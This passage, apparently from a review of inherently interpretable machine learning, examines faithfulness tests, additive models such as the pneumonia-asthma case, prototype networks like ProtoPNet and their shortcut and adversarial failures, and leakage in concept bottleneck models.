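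To measure the problem, they trained a separate evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels. The evaluator learned what any set of pixels reveals about the digit, but could not learn the selector's code. It identified the digit from L2X's chosen pixels 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. In the same test on X-rays that showed either an enlarged heart or a normal one, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. A new predictor trained on the selected parts could also learn the code, so that more obvious check could miss the problem.

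Jethani and colleagues also proved that the training objective itself can favour the code. The best strategy is to select at most one feature if the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many input features as possible answers, and training penalises longer selections.

Selectors can also omit the input that determined which other inputs they selected. In one medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. A selector could use the blood test to pick the scan, then leave the blood test out of the explanation. In three synthetic datasets built this way, the deciding variable mattered in every case, yet L2X selected it only 24% to 62% of the time.

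Training the predictor on randomly hidden pixels instead of the selector's choices can repair the fault. The method that did this classified 93.8% of digits correctly and still scored 86.7% with the independent evaluator. Two radiologists also ranked its selections on X-rays well above those of the other methods.

### Which test checks which condition?

Inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue for testing it the same way as a post-hoc explanation. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies a model, so a determined critic will nearly always find some input on which the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The Guide Labs definition allows for such answers of degree because it includes a tolerance and a minimum coverage.

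People have a limited role in these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. A more informative test gives people an input and its explanation, asks them to predict the model's output, and scores their predictions against what the model does. This test still has a loophole, since someone who had learned L2X's pixel code could predict its answers perfectly. The loophole is harder to exploit when people must predict what the model will do after a specific change to the input.

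Tests need controls because, as Madsen and colleagues note, probes have recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations. Results can also depend on the type of network. Serrano and Smith cautioned that attention with several heads, as in transformers, might behave differently from the single layers they studied.

| Test | What researchers do | Condition it checks |
|---|---|---|
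| Intervention | Change a readable quantity and compare the new output with the predicted one | Nativeness and agreement |
| Occlusion | Hide the inputs that supposedly mattered, and try several ways of filling the gap | Agreement, and validity if the result depends on the filling |
| Reconstruction from the readable part | Remove the residual and see how much of the output survives | Coverage |
| Nonsense or random controls | Repeat the analysis with random labels, equal weights or an untrained network | Interpretation |
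| Weak as well as strong activations | Check whether a label still fits when the quantity is small | Interpretation |
| Repeat runs | Train again from other random starting points | Whether the training procedure meets all five conditions reliably |
| Larger models | Repeat the tests as the network grows | Whether all five conditions hold at scale, especially coverage |
| Human prediction | Ask people to predict the output from the explanation, including after changes to the input | Interpretation |

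## Do rule lists, scoring systems and additive models pass these tests?

A short rule list passes nearly all of these tests by construction. The three rules for predicting arrests are the entire calculation, so their coverage is 100%, and anyone can use them to work out how a change in age or prior offences would affect the prediction. The bank's points table passes for the same reason.

Interpretation is the condition that a model's construction can't guarantee, because an input's name may not describe the numbers recorded under it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used data on pneumonia patients in which 91% of the heart rates were zero. Zero apparently stood for any normal heart rate. An algorithm could learn the rule "heart rate below 40" from such data. A doctor would take it to mean a dangerously slow pulse, but it would mostly apply to patients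 whose pulse was normal.

### One curve for each feature

A few rules can't use much of what a hospital knows about a patient. A generalized additive model can use far more, because it has a separate curve for every feature and adds up the values it reads off them:

score = baseline + curve 1 (feature 1) + curve 2 (feature 2) + …

When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the score is a logit, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−score). A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

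Suppose a model predicts death from pneumonia using only age and temperature. The values below are invented, but most are close to those Caruana and colleagues found.

| Patient | Baseline | Age | Temperature | Score | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, 37°C | −2.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −2.50 | 8% |
| Aged 40, 41.6°C | −2.20 | −0.25 | +1.00 | −1.45 | 19% |
| Aged 86, 37°C | −2.20 | +0.35 | −0.05 | −1.90 | 13% |
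| Aged 86, 41.6°C | −2.20 | +0.35 | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |

The fever adds 1.05 to the score at either age. It raises the chance of death by 11 percentage points for the younger patient and 17 for the older one, because the score is a logit, and the same increase in a logit can change the probability by different amounts. A reader with the two curves can work all of this out without running the model.

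Many additive models also include terms for a few pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues' model had one for age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest were at highest risk, but among the others risk rose with age, a pattern that two separate curves could not represent.

### Why did asthma seem to protect people?

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

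A less accurate method learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, it would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

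The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern too. They could have fixed it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not find out what similar patterns the networks contained. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and appeared to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, where someone could change the weight on asthma.

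Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, effects the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

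An expert can repair such a model by deleting a curve or redrawing it. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall. But the data cannot show how untreated asthma patients would have fared, so the expert has to draw the new curve from medical knowledge. Removing the asthma column and retraining is riskier, because the curves for related conditions would change and could reproduce the asthma effect.

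No faithfulness test would have found the problem, because the explanation matched the model's calculation. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer predicting what will happen under normal care, but wrong for deciding who gets that care. People noticed the problem because they could read the model and knew how hospitals work.

The story supports inspecting a readable model of the data more than it supports deploying one. The rules exposed a flaw in the data, and nobody examined the neural networks. A hospital could fit a readable model as a check and then use the black box. The project team answered that more accurate networks might have learned harmful patterns that did not appear in the rules.

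These models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built another one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It had 4,456 terms, so rather than examine them all, they showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One of these patients had a predicted chance of about 93%, and the six contributions, all from drugs, added 1.54 to the score. Getting from the average rate of 9% to 93% takes nearly 5 points, so the six account for less than a third of the increase, although the full set of terms explains the prediction exactly.

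### Equal accuracy, different curves

Anyone who fits an additive model has to choose an algorithm to estimate its curves. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several algorithms on ten datasets in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* The four best had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, yet their curves could differ greatly.

One of the datasets was the Broward County data on which researchers had compared COMPAS with the three rules. One algorithm, which fits the most informative feature at each step, produced a model in which race had almost no effect on predicted risk. Another, which fits smooth curves called splines, produced a model in which race had a strong effect. The two models' AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743. In the spline model, predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay, while in a third algorithm's model length of stay made no difference.

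This is possible because race correlates with age and criminal record, as Rudin pointed out about ProPublica's analysis. An auditor who saw only the flat line might conclude that the data contained no racial disparity.

Chang and colleagues found that models using fewer features could also do worse for small groups. In census data, the version that favoured informative features had a prediction loss 5% higher overall than the version that used every feature in turn, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was listed as "other". In the Broward County data, the loss was 6% higher for 31 Asian defendants but 2% lower for 11 Native Americans, though estimates for groups this small are unreliable.

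Some features of a curve come from the algorithm rather than the data. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from known curves and checked whether each algorithm recovered them. Methods based on decision trees produced a sudden jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. The same tendency was useful on real intensive-care data. Someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332, and the tree-based curve dropped sharply at that number, while the spline smoothed the drop away. A sudden jump may therefore come from a fault in the data or from the algorithm, and a reader can't tell which by looking at the curve.

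All these curves are faithful, because each correctly describes the model it belongs to. They contradict one another only when read as descriptions of the world. If Ana's bank uses one of these models, she can see from its debt curve exactly how debt affected her score, but an economist may learn little from the curve about why people default.

### Which of many good models should the bank use?

Equally accurate models can also give the same person different decisions. Suppose the bank finds a second points table that predicts defaults as well as the first, but gives 2 points for several recent loan applications instead of for heavy debts. Ana has made only one application, so she scores 3 on this table and gets the loan. If the bank uses the first table, she can see exactly why it refused her, but she can't see why it chose that table over the second.

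Rudin and her co-authors argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) that this abundance is an advantage. Good models differ in their fairness, their complexity and the features they rely on, so the bank can choose among them instead of accepting the first one its software finds. For instance, it could prefer a table whose items applicants can change.

Researchers can also study a feature's importance across all the good models, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes. If every accurate model relies on debt, the bank has good grounds for saying that debt matters. If some rely on it heavily and others not at all, the bank cannot tell from the data whether it matters. Breiman suggested combining good models into one, but many combinations may be equally good, so the same problem may remain.

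The defence works against the argument that multiplicity is a reason to prefer black boxes, because black boxes have the same problem and it is harder to see in them. It helps Ana less, because she receives only one decision and one set of reasons, while the bank can compare a thousand tables.

### Can people use what they can read?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four randomized experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. They saw either the model's weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded prices for all the ordinary ones.

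In the first experiment, 998 people worked with a model and 252 without one. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

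One apartment at the end had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this odd combination and priced it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result. On ordinary apartments, seeing the simple model's weights didn't make people follow it more closely, although on average they would have done better by copying its predictions.

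The third experiment asked 1,000 people to estimate every price before they saw the model, and the difference in correcting mistakes disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference returned, except among those warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who could calculate the model's high price may also have kept their own estimates too close to it.

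The participants were laypeople doing a single task, and an experienced loan officer might behave differently. But contrary to a common assumption, being able to read the small model did not help people overrule it when it was wrong. The researchers had found the misleading apartments by looking at the weights, and they note that a black box would have made this harder. In these experiments, as in the pneumonia project, readability was most useful to people who examined the model before anyone relied on it.

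### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models could usually match black boxes on tables of meaningful data. Boosted trees were then the usual black-box competitor. They add up hundreds of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models, which are transformers trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables, have since overtaken boosted trees. To make a prediction about Ana, the transformer takes in her file and the bank's whole table of past borrowers, without further training.

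*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that compares all these methods. The results below cover 51 datasets and 99 methods and come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds each curve from many small decision trees.

| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
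| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains both measures. A lead of 400 Elo points means a method should win on about 91% of datasets. By the same formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The gap in the last column is how far the best method's error falls below the given method's, averaged over the datasets. These averages suggest that the EBM's error is roughly 4% higher than LightGBM's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's.

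The EBM's rating is for a combination of several tuned models, which is harder to interpret than a single model. A single tuned EBM scored 1,220. The EBM was 114 points behind LightGBM at classification and 365 behind at predicting quantities. In the 2025 results, its average gap to the lowest error was 14.4%, compared with 8.3% for LightGBM. Both gaps have grown as the best methods have improved.

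Additive models did better in other comparisons. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. They then removed whole regions from the training data of 22 datasets and tested the model on those regions. Its accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22. That matters to a bank whose future applicants may not resemble its past ones, although the researchers chose the regions to be difficult. Their model also includes every pair of features, so for the forty numbers in Ana's file it would have 40 curves and 780 heat maps.

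*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall. But in classification, most methods' results overlapped too much for a stable ranking, so a bank may lose little by choosing the one its staff find easiest to read.

Rudin maintained in 2025 that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, because it includes no rule lists or points tables and doesn't separate noisy problems from others. But the general claim that readability doesn't reduce performance on tabular data is harder to defend than it was in 2019. The average loss in performance is small compared with boosted trees, but not compared with the best foundation models. A bank can measure the loss on its own data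 before deciding whether to accept it.

### When the inputs are not readable

Seven of the 46 features in the pneumonia data were findings from chest X-rays, such as whether a lung had collapsed. Someone had to look at each X-ray and record these findings. If a hospital used a neural network to do this instead, every curve in the additive model would remain as readable as before. But the network might be responding to the word "portable" in the X-ray image, as in Rudin's example, and nobody could tell that from the curve for "collapsed lung".

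The same limit applies when only the last step of a black box is readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer of tabular foundation models so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as existing ones. Ana could see which past borrowers counted most towards her refusal and check the average, but not why they were rated as similar to her, because the layers that compute similarity are still opaque.

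An additive model of raw images has no meaningful features to draw curves for. A curve could show how one pixel's brightness affects the score, but moving the camera slightly would put a different part of the scene at that pixel. An additive model of free text could have a curve for each word, but it would give "not good, but cheap" and "good, but not cheap" the same score because they contain the same words.

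Open-ended tasks also have too many possible outputs. An additive model needs a separate set of curves for each possible answer, so 46 features and ten answers require 460 curves. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that even fairly simple additive models become hard to interpret when there are more than two classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. For images and text, then, a network first has to turn the raw input into a manageable number of features, and people have to find out what those features mean.

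## Do prototype networks decide by resemblances that people can see?

Prototype networks give learned features a meaning by tying each one to a piece of a photograph. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Rudin co-authored the paper and later used ProtoPNet to extend her argument to images. To explain why it classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, ProtoPNet displays part of the bird's photograph beside part of a training photograph of that species. The user is meant to conclude that the two parts look alike.

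### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. An ordinary image network, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of latent patches. Each latent patch is a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. The network measures the distance from every latent patch to each of 2,000 stored lists of the same length, ten for each species. These stored lists are the prototypes.
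3. For each prototype, it converts the distance to the closest latent patch into a similarity score.
4. It adds up the scores for each species, using a set of weights, and chooses the species with the highest total. A species' own prototypes count in its favour, and training pushes the weights on other species' prototypes towards zero.

The score in step 3 is

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

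where d is the straight-line distance between the latent patch and the prototype. The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the two are identical. The original squares the distance, although some later papers print the formula without the square.

Suppose that ε is 0.0001 and that each list has only two numbers. The prototype is (0.9, 0.1).

| Latent patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
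|---|---|---|
| Near: (0.9, 0.2) | 0² + 0.1² = 0.01 | ln(1.01 / 0.0101) = 4.6 |
| Far: (0.1, 0.7) | 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 | ln(2 / 1.0001) = 0.7 |

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an image of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 for similarity to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. A perfect match would score 9.2.

During the first stage of training, the prototypes can be any lists of numbers. Training pulls at least one latent patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all the photograph's patches away from prototypes of other species. The prototypes may not match anything in a real photograph, so there would be nothing to show the user. ProtoPNet therefore replaces each one with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of the same species, a step called projection. Chen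 and colleagues proved that projection doesn't change correct predictions made with enough confidence if it moves the prototypes only a little. Training then adjusts the final weights.

To draw the picture, the software enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and puts a box around the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

ProtoPNet was about as accurate as Rudin reported. It correctly classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of cropped bird photographs, depending on which of six backbones it used. Its accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points worse to 2.9 points better than that of the same backbones used in the ordinary way.

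### What "looks like" has to mean

ProtoPNet meets the conditions of nativeness and agreement because its scores determine the answer through a sum that anyone can redo, but the interpretation of those scores is in doubt.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the explanation assumes the network gives two patches a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a person. If the network matches patches that look nothing alike, or separates patches that look the same, the user can't see why. To find the reason, the user would have to understand the latent representation, which the pictures were supposed to make unnecessary.

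Taken literally, this standard is so strict that a network fails it with one counterexample. It matters more how often the similarity a network computes differs from the similarity people see, and whether this happens in ordinary use.

### A head on a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones. They chose photographs that a network classified correctly and in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype matching the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the prototype's score there and raise it elsewhere. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the network still named the right species after the changes, but the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, and its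 score there was higher than its original score on the head.

They also tested this on 200 correctly classified photographs, using the five highest-scoring prototypes in each. For 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34, they could move at least one of the five to an arbitrary new place.

The experiment shows that a very high score can occur without any visible resemblance, and that users cannot detect this by checking whether the answer is correct. Researchers already knew that specially designed noise can fool image networks, and because this noise would not occur by accident, the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary photographs.

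In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues disturbed the photographs with JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files that leaves faint marks people barely notice. They picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all photographs of those species to 20% quality, left the rest uncompressed and trained new networks on the full set. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the uncompressed originals.

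| Backbone | Accuracy with the same compression | Accuracy without compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had evidently learned to use the compression marks, which were enough to rule out half the species. Removing the marks from a photograph sharply lowered the score of its best-matching prototype and often changed which prototypes scored highest. Yet the explanations for compressed photographs looked sensible, and nothing in them indicated compression.

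This is the more damaging result, because readable models are supposed to expose flaws in data, as the additive model did with asthma in the pneumonia project. Here the flaw changed accuracy by more than 30 points, but people could not see it in the pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to notice in medical images than in photographs of birds.

### Can people see the resemblance?

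In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 people recruited online to find out whether visual explanations help people judge a model's predictions. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. They also tested two methods that produce heat maps, the post-hoc Grad-CAM and the inherently interpretable BagNet. The participants weren't bird experts and didn't see the species' names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

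In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to choose the correct one, so chance accuracy was 25%. The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
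|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

People believed wrong predictions less often when shown ProtoPNet's explanations than when shown Grad-CAM's, but ProtoPNet's explanations were also less useful for finding the right species. Overall, the built-in explanations had no clear advantage over the post-hoc ones.

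Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the part of the photograph it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, or practically none. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation, but their reported p-values correspond to only about ten data points, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

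Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised *HIVE* for relying on fine-grained ratings and for hiding the similarity scores. They also objected to ProtoPNet's boxes, which can include part of a bird when the network is responding to the background. In their own study, they outlined the matched region exactly and included only participants who had passed a qualifying test. They compared six prototype designs on birds, cars and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals.

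People found most individual prototypes reasonable, accepting 66% of ProtoPNet's and 95% of those from TesNet, a later design. But when they saw a prototype next to the region it matched, they judged the two to be alike in only 40% of cases for ProtoPNet and 43% for TesNet, the highest rate of any design tested. This is stronger evidence than the noise experiment that the network's similarity differs from the similarity people see, because nobody had altered the photographs.

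In a further test of ProtoPNet, people saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for an image and correctly guessed which class the network had chosen 96% of the time. Each prototype came with a class number and a relative score, so they could have guessed correctly from the numbers without looking at the pictures. The result shows that people can follow how the scores decide the class, but not that they can see the resemblances being scored.

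Davoodi and colleagues also restricted this test to images where the ten prototypes alone led to the same decision as the full set. For one design, ProtoPool, that was true of only 12% of decisions on the bird data. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) similarly points out that the best-matching prototypes don't guarantee the class, since scores left out of the explanation could change it. The paper proposes explanations with enough information to guarantee the class. These would be more complete, but the user still wouldn't know why any particular score was high.

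### Classifying birds by parts of cars

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) examines whether a prototype network's accuracy depends on its prototypes showing the right kind of object. The paper uses ProtoViT, a network designed to produce clearer prototypes (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*). ProtoViT's backbone is a vision transformer, which processes pieces of an image much as a language model processes tokens. Each prototype consists of up to four pieces that can shift relative to one another, so a match can follow the shape of a wing instead of filling a rectangle.

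Baniecki and Biecek replaced the bird prototypes with the most similar latent patches they could find in photographs of cars, then adjusted the network's final weights.

| Backbone | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

With the best backbone, the network lost only 1.5 points when it compared birds with cars. In one explanation, the main reason for classifying a bird as a least auklet was that its eye matched a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. Other explanations matched blue feathers with blue paint.

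The network was nearly as accurate with car prototypes as with bird prototypes, so accuracy is poor evidence that a prototype stands for what people see in it. Nobody would be fooled by the car prototypes, because anyone can see that they are cars. But when an accurate network displays birds' heads, people assume that it is accurate because it has learned what those heads look like. The experiment doesn't prove that the original bird prototypes were meaningless, since an eye and a headlight look somewhat alike and the adjusted weights may have made up for poor matches.

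It also casts doubt on projection. Ma and colleagues argue that several rival designs skip this step and so aren't inherently interpretable, because their prototypes are arbitrary lists of numbers with no definite picture. Projection gives each prototype a definite picture, but it doesn't ensure that the network uses the features a person would notice in it.

Baniecki and Biecek think people overlook this because they look for a resemblance between any two patches shown side by side and usually find one. They also showed that tampering with a prototype network can change its decisions while keeping its explanations plausible.

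### Making the scores follow what people see

Hoffmann and colleagues tried two repairs to prototype networks rather than rejecting them. One was adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images containing noise designed to mislead it. This reduced the share of photographs in which they could move a prototype, but it had a serious drawback.

| Backbone | Prototype moved, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
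|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% → 34.0% | 75.8% → 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0% → 27.0% | 79.6% → 58.8% |

The other repair was to compress randomly chosen photographs of all species during training, so that compression no longer indicated the species. The networks then classified 76% to 78% of uncompressed photographs correctly, about as many as networks trained without any compression. Their similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. Developers can use this repair only if they know about the disturbance in advance.

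PIP-Net, a later design, builds a similar idea into its training, which rewards the network for assigning two altered versions of the same piece of an image to the same prototype. It uses each position in a latent patch as the score for one prototype instead of storing a list of prototypes.

These repairs address the gap itself by changing what affects the scores. But they mainly train the network to ignore certain differences that people also ignore, such as compression or a change in brightness. They don't ensure that two patches with similar scores will look alike to a person.

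*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on four datasets, using 22 measures. PIP-Net did best overall. Its scores were the most stable when the researchers changed the colours or added noise, blur and compression. On the bird photographs, it was 74.0% accurate, against 70.2% for ProtoPNet. It had an average of 68 prototypes active in each photograph, few enough that someone could conceivably look through them, while ProtoPNet had 1,348.

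But none of the three designs had prototypes that consistently matched one part of a bird. A prototype that seemed to have a clear meaning in one photograph usually matched several different things across the test set. ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured simple colours and shapes. Schlinge and colleagues' networks were less accurate than those in the original papers, by 5 to 10 points for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, so better-trained versions might do better on these measures too.

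### Showing the right place

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different fault: the box ProtoPNet draws on an image can be much smaller than the area that can affect the score. A latent patch's receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, is the entire image in most of the backbones used for prototype networks, and averages about 70% of the image even in the most restricted one. ProtoPNet's box covers only the top 5% of the enlarged score map. A score that seems to come from a bird's head could therefore depend partly on the branch behind it.

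PixPNet limits its receptive fields and draws its boxes to match them. Its reported accuracy is competitive with that of other prototype networks. The restriction changes the computation as well as the picture, so nothing outside the box can have affected the score. The box therefore shows where the evidence came from but not what it was, since the network could be responding to compression marks inside the box instead of feathers.

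Other repairs change the picture but not what the network matches. Davoodi and colleagues replaced boxes with outlines, and Schlinge and colleagues traced each score back through the network to the pixels behind it. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) introduced a way to check such pictures by altering the image outside the highlighted region. If the picture is right, the score shouldn't change. Schlinge and colleagues applied this kind of check to their own pictures, with mixed results. Better pictures are still useful, since they can reveal that a supposed head prototype responds to the background.

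ProtoViT's flexible prototypes also mostly improve what people see. Ma and colleagues report that its prototypes are coherent and its explanations faithful, and the network is more accurate than most earlier designs. But Baniecki and Biecek were able to substitute cars for birds in this same network. The more recent design in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) still relies on latent similarity and on projecting prototypes onto training patches.

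### What the newer measures miss

Researchers now often report a consistency score, which *OPAL* (2026) describes as measuring whether a prototype matches the same labelled part across images of its class. A network that recognised heads by marks left by image compression could still score well, because its prototype would match the head in each image. The score also requires photographs with labelled parts, which only one of the five datasets in *OPAL* had.

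*Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures visible similarity more directly. Asking people wasn't feasible, so it uses two automated measures that roughly track human judgement. Its prototypes resembled the input about 17% more closely on these measures than the best rival's did. A user would probably find these matches more convincing, but two patches that look very alike can still get a high score for a reason nobody can see, as happened with the compressed photographs.

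To find that reason, researchers have to change one property at a time, such as colour or texture, and see whether the score changes. Baniecki and Biecek mention one design that partly separates these properties by handling colour apart from other visual features. For applications where security matters, they suggest concept bottleneck models instead, in which people name the concepts before training.

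## Do concept bottleneck models decide through their named concepts?

With a prototype network, people have to guess in what way two patches are similar to the model. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose and name the concepts before training, so this guesswork should be unnecessary. Early models of this kind fell behind ordinary deep networks in accuracy, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed that newer ones could match or nearly match them.

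### From image to scores to answer

Koh and colleagues write the model as

y = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g is a deep network that turns the image into concept scores, and f is a small model that turns the scores into the answer y. People can't read g, but f receives nothing of the image except the scores.

They built two such models. One graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The other identified the 200 species in the CUB bird photographs from 112 yes-or-no attributes. They compared three ways of training, with these results on the birds:

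| Training | How f learns | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the true concept labels, separately from g | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | From g's scores, once g is finished | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | Together with g | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | Without concepts | 82.5% | – |

Joint training minimises

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

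so a small λ allows training to adjust the concept scores for the sake of the answer. For the birds, λ was 0.01. On the X-rays, all three versions did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better.

The design also lets people correct the model's concept scores, which researchers call an intervention. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and f recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. They noted that interventions make sense only if the scores correspond to the true concepts, and they took high concept accuracy as a sign of this. Later work showed that concept accuracy can be perfect even when the scores represent something else.

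### How a correct score can give away the answer

Suppose two bird species both have red wings. The network scores "red wing" at 0.99 for every photograph of the first species and at 0.90 for every photograph of the second. If any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the network's concept accuracy is perfect. But the label predictor f can learn to name the first species when the score is above 0.95 and the second when it is below, and it will always be right. Red wings can't distinguish these species, so the score must contain other information about the image, such as beak shape.

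A reader would see "red wing" given as the reason in both cases. If someone intervenes by confirming that a bird of the second species has a red wing and raising the score from 0.90 to 1, the model will switch to the wrong species.

Researchers call this extra information leakage and define it using mutual information. I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, measured here in bits. If the two species are equally common, there is one bit of uncertainty about which one a photograph shows. Let C be the true concept, Ĉ the network's score and Y the species. Knowing that the wing is red removes none of the uncertainty, so I(C;Y) = 0, but knowing the score removes all of it, so I(Ĉ;Y) = 1.

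Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage:

- **Task leakage:** a score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does, so I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y).
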